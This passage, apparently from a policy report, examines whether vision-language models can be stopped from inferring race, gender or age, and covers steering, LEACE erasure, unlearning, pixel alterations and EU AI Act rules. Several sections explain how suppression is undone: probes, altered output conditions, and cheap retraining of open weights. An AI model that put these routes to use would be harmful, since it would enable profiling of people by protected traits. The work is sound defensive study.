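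Suppression seems to weaken the model's other abilities only slightly, but the tests were poorly suited to detecting a loss. The 7B model scored between 0.7 points below and 3.4 points above the baseline on five general benchmarks, from which Kim and colleagues had removed the items involving people. They also report no overall loss on benchmarks that kept those items, but these mostly test other skills, such as reading diagrams or noticing whether an object is present. None of the benchmarks measures how much less useful descriptions are to blind users when every description says "a person".

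Kim and colleagues measured only text and ran no probe on the image encoder. They state that the 7B model and its baseline differ only in their training data. The standard LLaVA-1.5 recipe keeps the CLIP image encoder frozen throughout training, so both models should produce the same image embeddings. A probe on those embeddings would then recover race or gender equally well for both models.

Cleaning the encoder's training data might not remove demographic information. Krug and Stober's probes could separate age groups in networks trained only with labels for animals and objects.

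### Refusal training and steering

Safe-LLaVA's first rule is a simple form of refusal training. The developer adds examples in which a demographic question is followed by a refusal, and training on them makes similar replies more likely. This may not affect the model's image descriptions. GPT-4o refused every direct demographic question, but its image descriptions often revealed demographic traits.

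Steering changes a model's internal activity while it generates text. Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations*, tested it on LLaVA-1.5 in four steps:

1. They used 1,000 images and a prompt that made the model write about race or physical appearance. They also collected ordinary replies that mentioned neither.
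2. They averaged the model's internal activity over each set of replies and subtracted the ordinary average from the other.
3. They scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction u.
4. At every layer, they removed the part of the activity h that lies along u:

h′ = h − (u · h) u

On real photographs, steering reduced mentions of race by 65% according to a word count and 57% according to GPT-4o. Correcting the automatic counts with human labels gave an estimate of 62%, with a margin of error of 29 percentage points. So more than a third of the mentions probably remained.

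GPT-4o judged that 64.5% of the original descriptions and 64.3% of the steered ones matched the photograph. This check mainly penalised descriptions for details that were not in the picture, so it would mostly miss the removal of useful details by steering.

Ratzlaff and colleagues wanted to stop the model from representing the attribute at all, but they measured only the text it generated. The direction u separates replies that mention race from replies that don't, so removing it may leave intact whatever the model uses to recognise race.

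Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time*, extended the method to Llama-3.2-Vision and to gender and age. They also found that asking a model to correct itself can make it mention a demographic attribute more often. On one set of generated pictures, LLaVA-1.5 produced 790 race-related phrases without intervention. It produced 1,405 when they asked it to remove bias from its reply, and 2,627 when they also asked it to explain the bias, probably because an explanation has to name the attribute. On a set of real photographs, though, the simpler request reduced gender-related phrases from 617 to 275.

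Steering can also make a model refuse. Zhang, Akkus and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Cerberus*, report an average refusal rate of 93.3%, but the requests were for addresses, email addresses and phone numbers printed in images of tables and identity cards. They found a direction linked to private information and added a multiple of it to the weights of several layers, so the change needs no extra code when the model runs. They edited only the language model, not the image encoder. They also counted nonsensical output as a refusal, which somewhat inflates the refusal rate.

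In that study, the edited model sometimes guessed where a person lived by combining the printed name with its own description of the person in the picture. This failure is directly relevant to demographic inference because an edit that protects written facts can leave the model able to guess from appearance.

### Erasure from the embedding

Adversarial training changes how an encoder represents images. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the protected attribute from the embedding. The encoder learns its normal task and also learns to make the adversary fail:

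encoder's loss = task loss − λ × adversary's loss

The adversary's loss is high when it predicts the attribute poorly, so subtracting that loss from the encoder's training loss trains the encoder to hide the attribute. A larger λ gives more weight to hiding it, but usually reduces performance on the main task somewhat.

The encoder learns to defeat only the adversary it trains against. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) notes that this training can be unstable and that a classifier trained afterwards may still recover the attribute. An assessor should therefore train several new probes on the finished embeddings instead of relying on the adversary's final score.

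#### Linear erasure with LEACE

Linear erasure leaves the encoder unchanged and applies a fixed calculation to its output. It is closely related to steering. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a direction, as in the formula for h′, is a special case of the erasure method LEACE in which the entries of the embedding are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance one.

*LEACE* (2023) handles embeddings without these properties. Let X be the embedding and let Z be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The method makes the cross-covariance zero for every entry X_j of the embedding:

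Cov(X_j, Z) = E[X_j · Z] − E[X_j] · E[Z] = P(Z = 1) · (E[X_j | Z = 1] − E[X_j]) = 0

E stands for an average and P for a probability. The expression in brackets is the difference between the members' average and everyone's average. It is zero for every entry only if members and non-members have the same average embedding.

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, so if all groups have the same average embedding, they also have the same average score. *LEACE* proves that no linear probe can then achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the embedding. This holds for any convex loss function, the type that standard linear probes minimise. Nonlinear probes can still use other differences between groups, such as how widely each group's embeddings are spread.

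The calculation for an embedding x is:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

μ is the average embedding. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the direction that covaries with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result changes the embeddings as little as possible, measured by the average squared change.

In this invented example, four people have embeddings with two entries each.

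| Person | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (2, 3) | (1, 3) |
| 2 | A | (2, −3) | (1, −3) |
| 3 | B | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 4 | B | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |

With Z = 1 for group A, the cross-covariances before erasure are:

- First entry: (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5
- Second entry: (3 − 3 + 0 + 0)/4 − 0 × 0.5 = 0

The two entries are uncorrelated, so LEACE changes only the first, replacing it with its overall average, 1. Both groups then average (1, 0), and both cross-covariances are zero. Logistic regression, a common linear probe, gives every person a 50% chance of belonging to group A.

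A probe that squares the second entry still separates the groups perfectly, because the square is 9 for everyone in group A and 1 for everyone in group B. Even the straight cut "second entry above 2" classifies three of the four people correctly. LEACE's guarantee is about a probe's average loss, so some cuts can still help predict the group.

#### Tests on faces and chest X-rays

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same weakness in real face embeddings. They applied LEACE to embeddings from CLIP and three other image encoders, using celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". For each of 85 label pairs, they erased one label and measured how well classifiers could still predict the other. They then trained linear probes and small neural networks to recover the erased label. The table gives the range of average AUCs across the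 four encoders. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Probe after LEACE | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to compute the erasure | 0.5 |
| Linear, on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The first result is 0.5 by construction, so a developer who reports only that figure provides no evidence about new pictures. He and colleagues used the facial labels as stand-ins for sensitive attributes, so these numbers don't measure how well LEACE hides race.

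Erasure reduces task performance most when the hidden attribute is closely associated with the task. He and colleagues studied chest X-ray embeddings that a hospital might share for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. They erased information about whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. A linear classifier's AUC for the diagnosis fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a small neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure.

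A modified method removed only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. It raised the linear classifier's AUC to 0.865 and left the tube about as detectable as LEACE did. A developer who erased gender from a general vision model could face a similar problem with beards, because beards and gender are strongly associated.

Simai and colleagues try to block nonlinear probes too. Their encoder turns an embedding into an erased version, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original from that version and the attribute's true value. A penalty pushes the erased version towards statistical independence from the attribute. They prove that if reconstruction and independence were both perfect, the erased version would keep everything in the original except the attribute.

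Training may not reach either condition. The proof also assumes that the attribute is independent of all other information in the embedding, which is unlikely for faces. The experiments used text embeddings, so they provide no direct evidence about photographs.

#### Suppression in behavioural biometrics

*Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues, 2026) compares four suppression methods on systems that recognise people by their voice, gaze, typing or walk. One method removes the parts of the embedding most closely tied to a demographic attribute, and another reduces the statistical dependence between the embedding and the attribute. The third, PASS, tries to hide the attribute while preserving the embedding's overall structure, and the fourth uses an adversary. After suppression, Khan and colleagues tried four kinds of probe, three of them nonlinear,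 and reported the result from the best one.

They measured the loss of verification accuracy with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. The table gives both measures as percentages, and chance is 50% for each.

| Embedding | Method | Gender accuracy before | Gender accuracy after | Equal error rate before | Equal error rate after |
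|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, ECAPA-TDNN | Adversary | 86.1 | 52.1 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Voice, WavLM | Adversary | 94.8 | 57.0 | 4.64 | 4.84 |
| Typing with motion sensors, BehaveFormer | Removal of parts | 63.5 | 55.4 | 12.2 | 44.7 |
| Typing with motion sensors, BehaveFormer | Adversary | 63.5 | 53.4 | 12.2 | 13.0 |

Suppression worked best on the voice embeddings, although they had revealed gender most clearly. From the pattern of results, Khan and colleagues suggest that gender is easy to separate from identity in voices but not in typing. Their conclusion that typing embeddings resist all four methods is too strong, because the adversary brought gender prediction from the BehaveFormer embeddings close to chance with little harm to their performance. The methods did less well on most of the other typing embeddings.

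Some attempts to suppress an attribute made it easier to recover. With PASS, the accuracy of gender prediction on one set of gaze embeddings rose from 56.9% to 79.2%. That dataset has only 96 people, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but smaller increases also appeared in larger datasets. A developer therefore has to test a method on the model it is meant for. Any loss of performance is also harder to measure in a general vision model, because people use it for many tasks besides recognising individuals.

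### Altering the photograph

*PrivMark* protects a photograph by changing its pixels slightly before anyone shares it. It needs the weights of one vision-language model, so this defence benefits from open models. The method first finds a direction v in the model's internal activity, pointing towards either refusals or descriptions that leave out demographic details. It then searches for a pixel change δ that pushes the activity H in that direction:

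maximise cos(H(x + δ) − H(x), v), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

Here x is the photograph and ε is a small limit. Once the photograph is altered, the person sharing it needs no further access to a model and doesn't have to know what questions others will ask.

The table shows the percentage by which the versions aimed at descriptions reduced demographic words. It also gives accuracy on OK-VQA, a test of general questions about pictures.

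| Model | Reduction in demographic words | OK-VQA, original pictures | OK-VQA, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.8 | 62.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.4 | 63.1 | 50.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 85.9 | 60.6 | 45.5 |

The headline figure of 85.9% applies only to InternVL3, whose OK-VQA accuracy fell from 60.6 to 45.5, or 75% of its original level. Ordinary blurring reduced demographic words by only 1.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and 35.0% for InternVL3.

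These versions did not also aim for refusals. When *PrivMark* combined both aims in one alteration for LLaVA-1.5, the reduction in demographic words fell to 47.8%, the refusal rate for direct questions was 53.2%, and OK-VQA accuracy fell to 43.6%. Combining the aims therefore weakens both protections and makes the picture less useful than pursuing either one alone.

*PrivMark* also tested pictures altered with LLaVA-1.5 and pictures altered with Qwen2.5-VL, each on seven other models. The next table compares the percentage reductions in demographic words with those from random noise of the same maximum strength.

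| Model answering | Random noise | Altered with LLaVA-1.5 | Altered with Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 7.0 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 11.6 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| GLM-4V | 13.5 | 37.7 | 26.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.5 | – | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 44.9 | 56.6 | – |
| GPT-4o | 13.2 | 20.3 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.1 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.4 | 24.0 | 35.0 |

The alterations beat random noise in every case, but by as little as 2.3 points, so protection against a model that the defender didn't use is unreliable. *PrivMark* also ran a face recognition network on the altered pictures and found that they changed the network's embeddings more than random noise did. That test concerned identity, so it doesn't show whether a dedicated classifier or a probe could still infer gender or race.

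*Who Can See Through You?* (2025) tries to limit the loss of usefulness by adjusting the pixels until the model refuses private questions but still answers ordinary ones.

Altering pixels protects only photographs that someone has treated beforehand. It does not protect pictures already in an archive, photographs taken by other people or footage from street cameras. *PrivMark* leaves open whether an attacker who knows its method could undo it, and warns against presenting the method to users as a privacy guarantee.

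## Whether suppression lasts once the weights are public

Most tests of suppression measure the model as its developer released it, but anyone who downloads an open model can alter it. A developer who wants to rely on suppression therefore needs to know whether the model still contains the demographic information, whether someone could easily teach it that information again if it doesn't, and whether they can remove the information without losing visual abilities that people need.

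Much of the evidence comes from related problems, such as hiding addresses, making models forget celebrities and removing their knowledge of viruses. Each differs from demographic inference in ways that affect whether suppression lasts.

### Information that remains inside the model

The November 2026 study *Beyond Output Suppression* tested whether models trained to withhold private details could still read them. It used 5,000 pictures that combined faces from FairFace with invented names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. It applied four existing methods that teach a model to give a safe answer in place of the private one to LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. It also tested its own method, VIPE.

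The table gives the leakage rate, which is the percentage of private details that a model disclosed. The researchers measured it under both ordinary and altered output conditions.

| Method | LLaVA, ordinary | LLaVA, altered | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 79.4 | 79.4 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0 | 80.0 | 0 | 94.0 |
| MemFlex | <0.1 | 80.1 | 26.3 | 97.3 |
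| DINM | 0.5 | 57.3 | 0.1 | 97.0 |
| Neural Gate | 0 | 72.9 | 0 | 53.8 |
| VIPE | 0 | <0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Standard fine-tuning appeared to work perfectly in the ordinary test, but under altered conditions LLaVA disclosed as much private information as it had before training. The study calls this illusory protection. Training had made the safe answer more likely than the private one, but the model could still give the private one.

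The researchers then looked for the cause inside the models. The training had substantially changed the visual features only in the last few layers, starting at about layer 30 of 36 in LLaVA. To find when the model had picked up the private details, the researchers replaced the visual features, one layer at a time, with those from the same picture without the private text. Any detail the model still disclosed must have come from earlier layers. With the replacement at layer 30, LLaVA still disclosed about 60% of the details, so it had read most of them before the layers that the training changed much.

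#### The proposed remedy

VIPE stands for Visual Intrinsic Privacy Erasure, and it changes the features in a middle layer as well as the answer. Each training example has three pictures: one with private text, the same one without that text, and one with harmless text. The method averages each picture's visual features, which gives f_p, f_m and f_b. The difference f_p − f_m represents what the private text adds, and training shrinks part of it:

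erasure loss = λ · ‖(I − P)(f_p − f_m)‖

P picks out the part of the difference that lies along f_b and a few random variations of it. The loss excludes that part so that the model can still read harmless text. The factor λ adjusts the strength for each example. A second loss trains the model to respond to the private picture as if the private text were missing.

VIPE also worked fairly well on a separate collection of private images, where leakage under altered conditions fell from 67.3% to 6.5% for LLaVA and from 81.7% to 8.7% for Qwen. On OCRBench v2, a test of reading and understanding text in pictures, LLaVA's score fell from 32.9% to 30.1% and Qwen's barely changed. Three methods that simply push a model away from private answers also resisted the altered conditions on the study's own pictures, but they lowered OCRBench scores to between 10.0% and 27.9%.

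These experiments concerned text in images, and the method would be hard to apply to race or gender because it needs pairs of pictures that are identical except for the private information. Such a pair is easy to make by deleting a phone number, but nobody can remove race from a face without changing the rest of the face. Both pictures in each pair also contained the same face, so VIPE did not train the models to suppress anything the face reveals. The main experiments did not retrain the protected models, so they don't show how quickly someone could restore the lost ability.

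#### Forgetting celebrities

Machine unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned something. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 unlearning methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They chose ten celebrities whom the model could usually name, and tried to make it forget three while still recognising the other seven. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

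| Method | Part of the model changed | Fails to name forgotten people | Fails to confirm them in a yes/no question | Still names the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.7 | 2.0 | 81.1 |
| Gradient ascent | All | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| UNDIAL | All | 99.7 | 36.0 | 2.7 |
| RAZOR | Image encoder | 94.0 | 7.0 | 40.3 |
| MMUnlearner | Selected parts | 100 | 59.0 | 86.9 |
| HFRU | Image encoder | 99.7 | 96.0 | 99.1 |

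Gradient ascent achieved perfect forgetting by destroying the model's ability to name anyone. RAZOR usually stopped the model from naming the three people, but the model still confirmed who they were 93% of the time when the question supplied the name. Confirming a name is weaker evidence of memory than producing one, because a model that tends to answer "yes" would also confirm it.

HFRU did best by a wide margin. The same five researchers developed it, so an independent test would be valuable.

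Background hints about a person's career recovered some of the names that unlearning had suppressed. The rate at which the model failed to name the person fell from 94% to 85% with RAZOR and from 96% to 67% with SLUG, another method that changes selected parts of the model. The unmodified model also named people more often with hints, so part of this effect is unrelated to unlearning.

Other work on unlearning also measures forgetting through a model's answers. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which used answers to questions about images, reports the strongest visual forgetting on three benchmarks, with no loss of accuracy on text-only questions. *Beyond Output Suppression* gives good reason to check the embeddings too. Newer benchmarks test more ways of retrieving the same fact. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) compares direct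 recall with indirect questions, and *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) tests whether forgetting carries over between text and images.

Success in removing a model's ability to name celebrities is only weak evidence that a developer could remove its ability to infer race or gender. Naming a celebrity depends on a link between one face and one name, and a model can lose that link while still representing the face in full detail. Race and gender are categories that appear in millions of training pictures, and their visual cues overlap with those for hair, clothing and age.

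### The cost of relearning

Researchers knew well before today's vision-language models that a network learns more than its task requires. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small network to classify gender in 23,000 faces, then trained a second classifier to predict race from the first network's embeddings. Gender and race were almost unrelated in this dataset, so the network could not have learned race as a shortcut to gender.

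They also tried two kinds of censoring, which is training meant to keep race out of the embedding. One used an adversary, and the other limited how much information the embedding could carry. The last column shows how well the second classifier did after an extra step meant to recover what the censoring had hidden. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Gender accuracy | Race accuracy | Race accuracy after attempted recovery |
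|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the commonest label | 52.3 | 42.5 | – |
| Uncensored | 90.4 | 62.2 | – |
| Censored with an adversary | 90.2 | 53.3 | 59.4 |
| Censored by limiting information | 88.2 | 53.3 | 54.3 |

Adversarial censoring removed nearly half of the advantage over guessing, but the recovery step restored most of what censoring had removed. Stronger censoring increased the accuracy of race predictions. When Song and Shmatikov trained the gender network on faces of a single race, its embeddings still revealed race with 61% to 62% accuracy in a test set with four races. Censoring could not have prevented this, because it needs training examples from the groups it is meant to hide.

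Song and Shmatikov's results are more mixed than their conclusion that censoring cannot suppress such attributes. For a network that sorted pictures into indoor and outdoor scenes, limiting information cut the accuracy of inferring the exact type of scene from 31.0% to 2.3%, close to the 1.4% expected by chance. Attempted recovery raised it only to 3.1%, and accuracy on the main task fell by just 1.6 points. The networks were tiny by current standards and took 50-by-50-pixel pictures as input. The experiments are good evidence that censoring can fail without any sign of failure in the main task, but they don't establish that it must fail.

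#### Retraining after unlearning

Lin and colleagues tested how much retraining it took to undo the unlearning of celebrities. Most methods lost much of their effect when the model was retrained on pictures of the unlearned people. Retraining on 1% of those pictures, roughly a dozen, removed more than 80% of SLUG's effect. MMUnlearner's effect lasted longest and weakened substantially only after retraining on at least half of the pictures.

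Retraining on unrelated pictures did not bring the names back, and it made the model worse at recognising the other celebrities. Restoring an ability therefore requires relevant data, but for race, gender and age, datasets such as FairFace are free.

#### Filtering before training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning something in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They removed documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, in some versions after a second check by a classifier, and trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on the rest. They found no loss of unrelated abilities.

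The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Several hundred steps or fewer undid earlier safeguards, most of which developers add after the main training. The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when a user supplied it with the question.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such retraining run costs about $50 in computing. Finding good training text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that their biology documents came from a project that cost more than $200,000.

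Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein sequences rather than ordinary text, training models of five sizes with and without proteins from viruses. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well on the others. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for no more than about $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rises with scale, since that model needed three to six times as much computing as one about a fifth its size, but it remains trivial for a company or a police force.

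Neither study trained a vision model, and O'Brien and colleagues list models that handle more than text as work still to do. There are several reasons to expect filtering to protect less well against demographic inference:

- **Demographic cues are everywhere.** O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data. Their strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. People appear in about 27% of the images in LAION-400M, by its auditors' count, and almost any of those images can teach a model something about age or gender.
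- **The missing data are easy to replace.** A dataset of dangerous biology takes experts to assemble. Labelled faces are a free download.
- **A probe needs no retraining.** Resistance to retraining gives no protection if the embeddings still contain the attribute.

Blurring faces in the training pictures would be a milder filter. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) found that this reduced networks' accuracy at naming the right object within five guesses by only 0.67% on average, which shows that object recognition depends little on faces. But a network could still pick up demographic cues from bodies, hair and clothes, which remain visible.

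Filtering might work better for small groups. A model probably learns what members of a minority look like from a limited number of captions that name the group, which resembles the precise knowledge O'Brien and colleagues had in mind. Labelled faces are also much scarcer for such groups, as in the Uyghur case, so anyone teaching the category to a model that had never learned it would still have to collect them. This hypothesis needs testing, and the model's general features could still make the category easy to learn from few examples.

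### Erasure without losing useful vision

Perfect erasure would mean that an embedding revealed nothing about an attribute to any classifier, however complex. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much other information could survive. Let X be the original embedding, A the attribute and Z the erased embedding:

if I(Z; A) = 0, then I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The quantity I measures shared information in bits. H(X | A) is the uncertainty about the original embedding that remains once the attribute is known.

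Suppose there are eight equally common faces, four from group A and four from group B. Identifying one face takes 3 bits, or 2 bits for someone who already knows the group. Perfect erasure of the group can therefore keep at most 2 bits. It reaches this limit by pairing each face from group A with a different face from group B and giving both the same code. Each of the four codes is then equally likely to come from either group.

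Losing one bit out of three, or out of the far larger number in a real embedding, may be acceptable if users don't need the lost information. The formula doesn't account for this because it counts all bits equally. Suppose two faces in group A have beards and none in group B does. Each bearded face then has to share a code with a beardless one, so the erased embedding no longer reliably shows who has a beard. The formula also assumes a finite number of possible embeddings, none of which occurs in both groups. Even when both assumptions hold, it may be impossible for any method to reach the limit on some data.

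#### What a useful label gives away

A developer could decide to keep the beard and erase everything else about gender. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 people:

| | Beard | No beard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Women | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Suppose 300 of 500 men and none of 500 women have beards. Someone who guesses "man" for everyone with a beard and "woman" for everyone else is right about 800 of the 1,000 people. A beard label therefore allows 80% accuracy even after all other information about gender has been perfectly erased, compared with 50% without the label. For the 300 bearded men, the guess is certain to be right, which can't be seen from the average.

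Any model that gives a useful answer also reveals whatever can be inferred from that answer. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) call this fundamental leakage in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*. In a set of 13,143 labelled face photographs, they found that even the label "attractive" revealed something about gender.

General vision models provide many such labels, and combining them can predict gender more accurately than using one alone. Suppose several labels each match gender 80% of the time for both men and women, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right 90% of the time with three labels and 94% with five. Real labels carry overlapping information, so the gain would usually be smaller, but a model that describes hair, clothing, makeup and jewellery supplies more than five labels.

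Stadler and colleagues also prove that when the correct label is always somewhat uncertain, as with judgements of whether someone is smiling, an embedding that helps predict the label must also reveal information about some other attribute. If an embedding lets a classifier recognise smiles with 90% accuracy, compared with 50% by guessing, its gain is 90/50 = 1.8. The embedding must then multiply the accuracy of a guess about some other attribute by about 1.8 or more, even for someone who already knows the label.

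The theorem does not identify that attribute, which may be trivial, and a developer may still be able to hide one chosen attribute such as race. In experiments, Stadler and colleagues reduced the leakage of the attribute they censored, but for every task they could find another attribute that leaked more than the task's own gain. A developer who suppresses race should therefore test whether related attributes, such as skin tone, have become easier to infer.

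#### The conflict between two kinds of erasure

He and colleagues proved in November 2026 that a developer who keeps a useful label must choose between global and task-conditional erasure. Global erasure, the aim of LEACE, gives men and women the same average embedding. Task-conditional erasure gives them the same average among people who share a label, such as everyone without a beard.

The collection of 1,000 people shows why these goals conflict. Take a linear score for beards that is 1 for people with a beard and 0 for people without one. It reveals nothing about gender beyond the beard, so it meets the task-conditional goal. But its average is 0.6 for men and 0 for women. For any score of this kind:

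average for men − average for women = β × (average with a beard − average without)

Here β is the share of men with beards minus the share of women with beards, which is 0.6. The difference in score between men and women disappears only if beards are equally common in both groups or if the score stops distinguishing beards.

Global erasure could instead shift the scores. If it lowers every man's score by 0.3 and raises every woman's by 0.3, both averages become 0.3. Bearded men now score 0.7, beardless men −0.3 and women 0.3. Among people without beards, the score now separates men from women perfectly, although both groups scored 0 before. Real scores are noisier, but He and colleagues show that some linear information about the attribute must remain among people with the same label.

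A standard privacy check can miss information that remains after suppression. In the chest X-ray test, a classifier given only the embeddings after LEACE detected the chest tube with an AUC of 0.804, below the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, but a hospital looking at those two scores might conclude that the embeddings revealed nothing extra. Another published method, which subtracts the average effect of a protected attribute, made detection among patients with the same diagnosis easier than it had been with the original embeddings.

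Task-conditional erasure suits a model with one known task. The developer accepts what the task's label reveals about the hidden attribute and tries to remove the rest. In the study's 85 pairs of facial labels, erasure helped mainly where the two labels were strongly associated, and complex classifiers could still recover the hidden attribute. The method suits a general vision model less well, because the developer can't plan for every label users may ask about, such as beards or headscarves. Erasing part of the image may not work either, since race cues in medical scans survived heavy filtering.

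For these reasons, a developer probably cannot completely remove gender, age or race from a general open model that still describes people well. The proofs alone don't rule this out, since they allow a single attribute to be hidden with some loss of performance. But that loss would probably be large, because so many useful details about people are associated with these attributes.

### What partial removal can still achieve

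Suppression can work well against people who don't try to get around it. A curious user who asks about a stranger's race and is refused may not try again. The benefit is larger for accidental disclosure, where nobody is trying to learn the attribute. Far fewer of Safe-LLaVA's descriptions mentioned gender than its baseline's, so if an archive published captions from Safe-LLaVA, a simple text search for gender would find far fewer people.

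Against someone determined, suppression can only raise the cost, and cheaper tools limit how much that matters:

cost to the misuser = min(cost of recovering the ability, cost of using another tool)

If recovering a suppressed capability costs $80 but a free classifier can make the same inference, suppression adds almost no protection. This is usually the case for gender and broad racial categories. For a small group that no existing tool recognises, making the inference another way may be expensive, so making recovery expensive too could protect people.

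With open weights, this protection may also end suddenly. One skilled person can restore the ability and publish the altered model, and everyone else can then download it without repeating the work. A developer can't prevent this, but can avoid overstating what suppression does. For example, a developer could report that "the model refused 99% of direct questions, and a new probe still recovered gender with 90% accuracy", which others can check. Saying "we removed gender from the model" would mislead users if the probe still works.

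## What laws, licences and provider policies forbid

When suppression fails, rules can still restrict what people do with a model. Laws can bind anyone who runs a copy, including people unknown to the developer. Licences and terms of service are private agreements that normally only the company issuing them can enforce. The EU's AI Act has the most specific rule on demographic inference. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in general, and some American states have narrower laws.

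| Rule | Attributes covered | Who must comply | Does it reach a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on biometric categorisation | Race, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics, union membership, sexual orientation, sex life | Suppliers and professional users | Yes, because it also bans use |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Other sensitive attributes; unclear for age and gender | Suppliers and professional users | Yes, from December 2027, except many older systems |
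| AI Act, duty to inform people | Any category inferred from biometric data | Professional users | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 9 | Ethnic origin, religion, politics, union membership, health, sexual orientation | Whoever decides why and how to process the data | Yes, except in purely private use |
| Illinois biometric law | None directly; it covers scans of face geometry | Private companies and individuals | Yes |
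| Colorado privacy rules | Ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation, citizenship | Mostly larger businesses | Yes |
| Apache 2.0 and MIT licences | None | – | No restriction on use |
| Llama 4 use policy | Demographic information in general | Anyone who accepts the licence | Yes, but Meta cannot see violations |
| OpenAI usage policies | "Sensitive attributes" | Users of OpenAI's services | No |

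### The ban in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act bans "biometric categorisation systems" that sort people individually by their biometric data to infer any of the six characteristics in the table's first row. The ban covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service for this purpose, and using it, and has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left this wording unchanged.

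The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images. Unlike the GDPR, it does not require that the data allow or confirm a person's identification, so a system can break the Act's ban even if it cannot recognise anyone.

The list omits age, gender, health and disability, although open models infer gender more accurately than race. The Act refers only to "race", while the GDPR refers to "racial or ethnic origin". A court would probably still treat software that picks out Uyghurs as inferring race, but the difference in wording leaves room for argument.

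*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the European Commission reads the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's examples of banned systems include one that claims to infer religion from faces or tattoos, and one that infers sexual orientation from social media photographs to choose advertisements. The Commission considers sorting people by skin or eye colour to be allowed, and it also excludes from the ban sorting by clothes or accessories, such as scarves and crosses.

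These limits matter for vision-language models because they process the whole image. On this reading, the ban covers an inference that someone is Muslim if the model bases it on the person's face, but not if it bases it on a headscarf. The user may not know which clue the model relied on. An inference from a picture of somebody's living room would also fall outside the ban, because furniture is not biometric data.

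It is less clear whether the ban covers software that only counts people by ethnicity. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats such "attribute estimation" as categorising a group, which the ban does not cover. But the Commission lists the same technique, including for ethnicity, as an example of categorising individuals. The Commission's reading fits the technology better, because such software usually labels each person before adding up the totals.

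The ban makes an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The European Commission justifies this by the need to check that training data represent all groups, for example so that a hiring algorithm does not disadvantage an ethnic minority. An auditor who labels faces by race can rely on the exception only if the pictures were lawfully obtained, which is often disputed for those collected from the web. Someone could also exploit the exception by calling a folder of protesters' photographs a "dataset", though the Commission's examples concern data quality, medical diagnosis and criminal investigations, and so give little support to that use.

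Since 2 August 2025, authorities have been able to fine violators of Article 5 up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in the first post in its series on the Act.

### High-risk systems and the current dates

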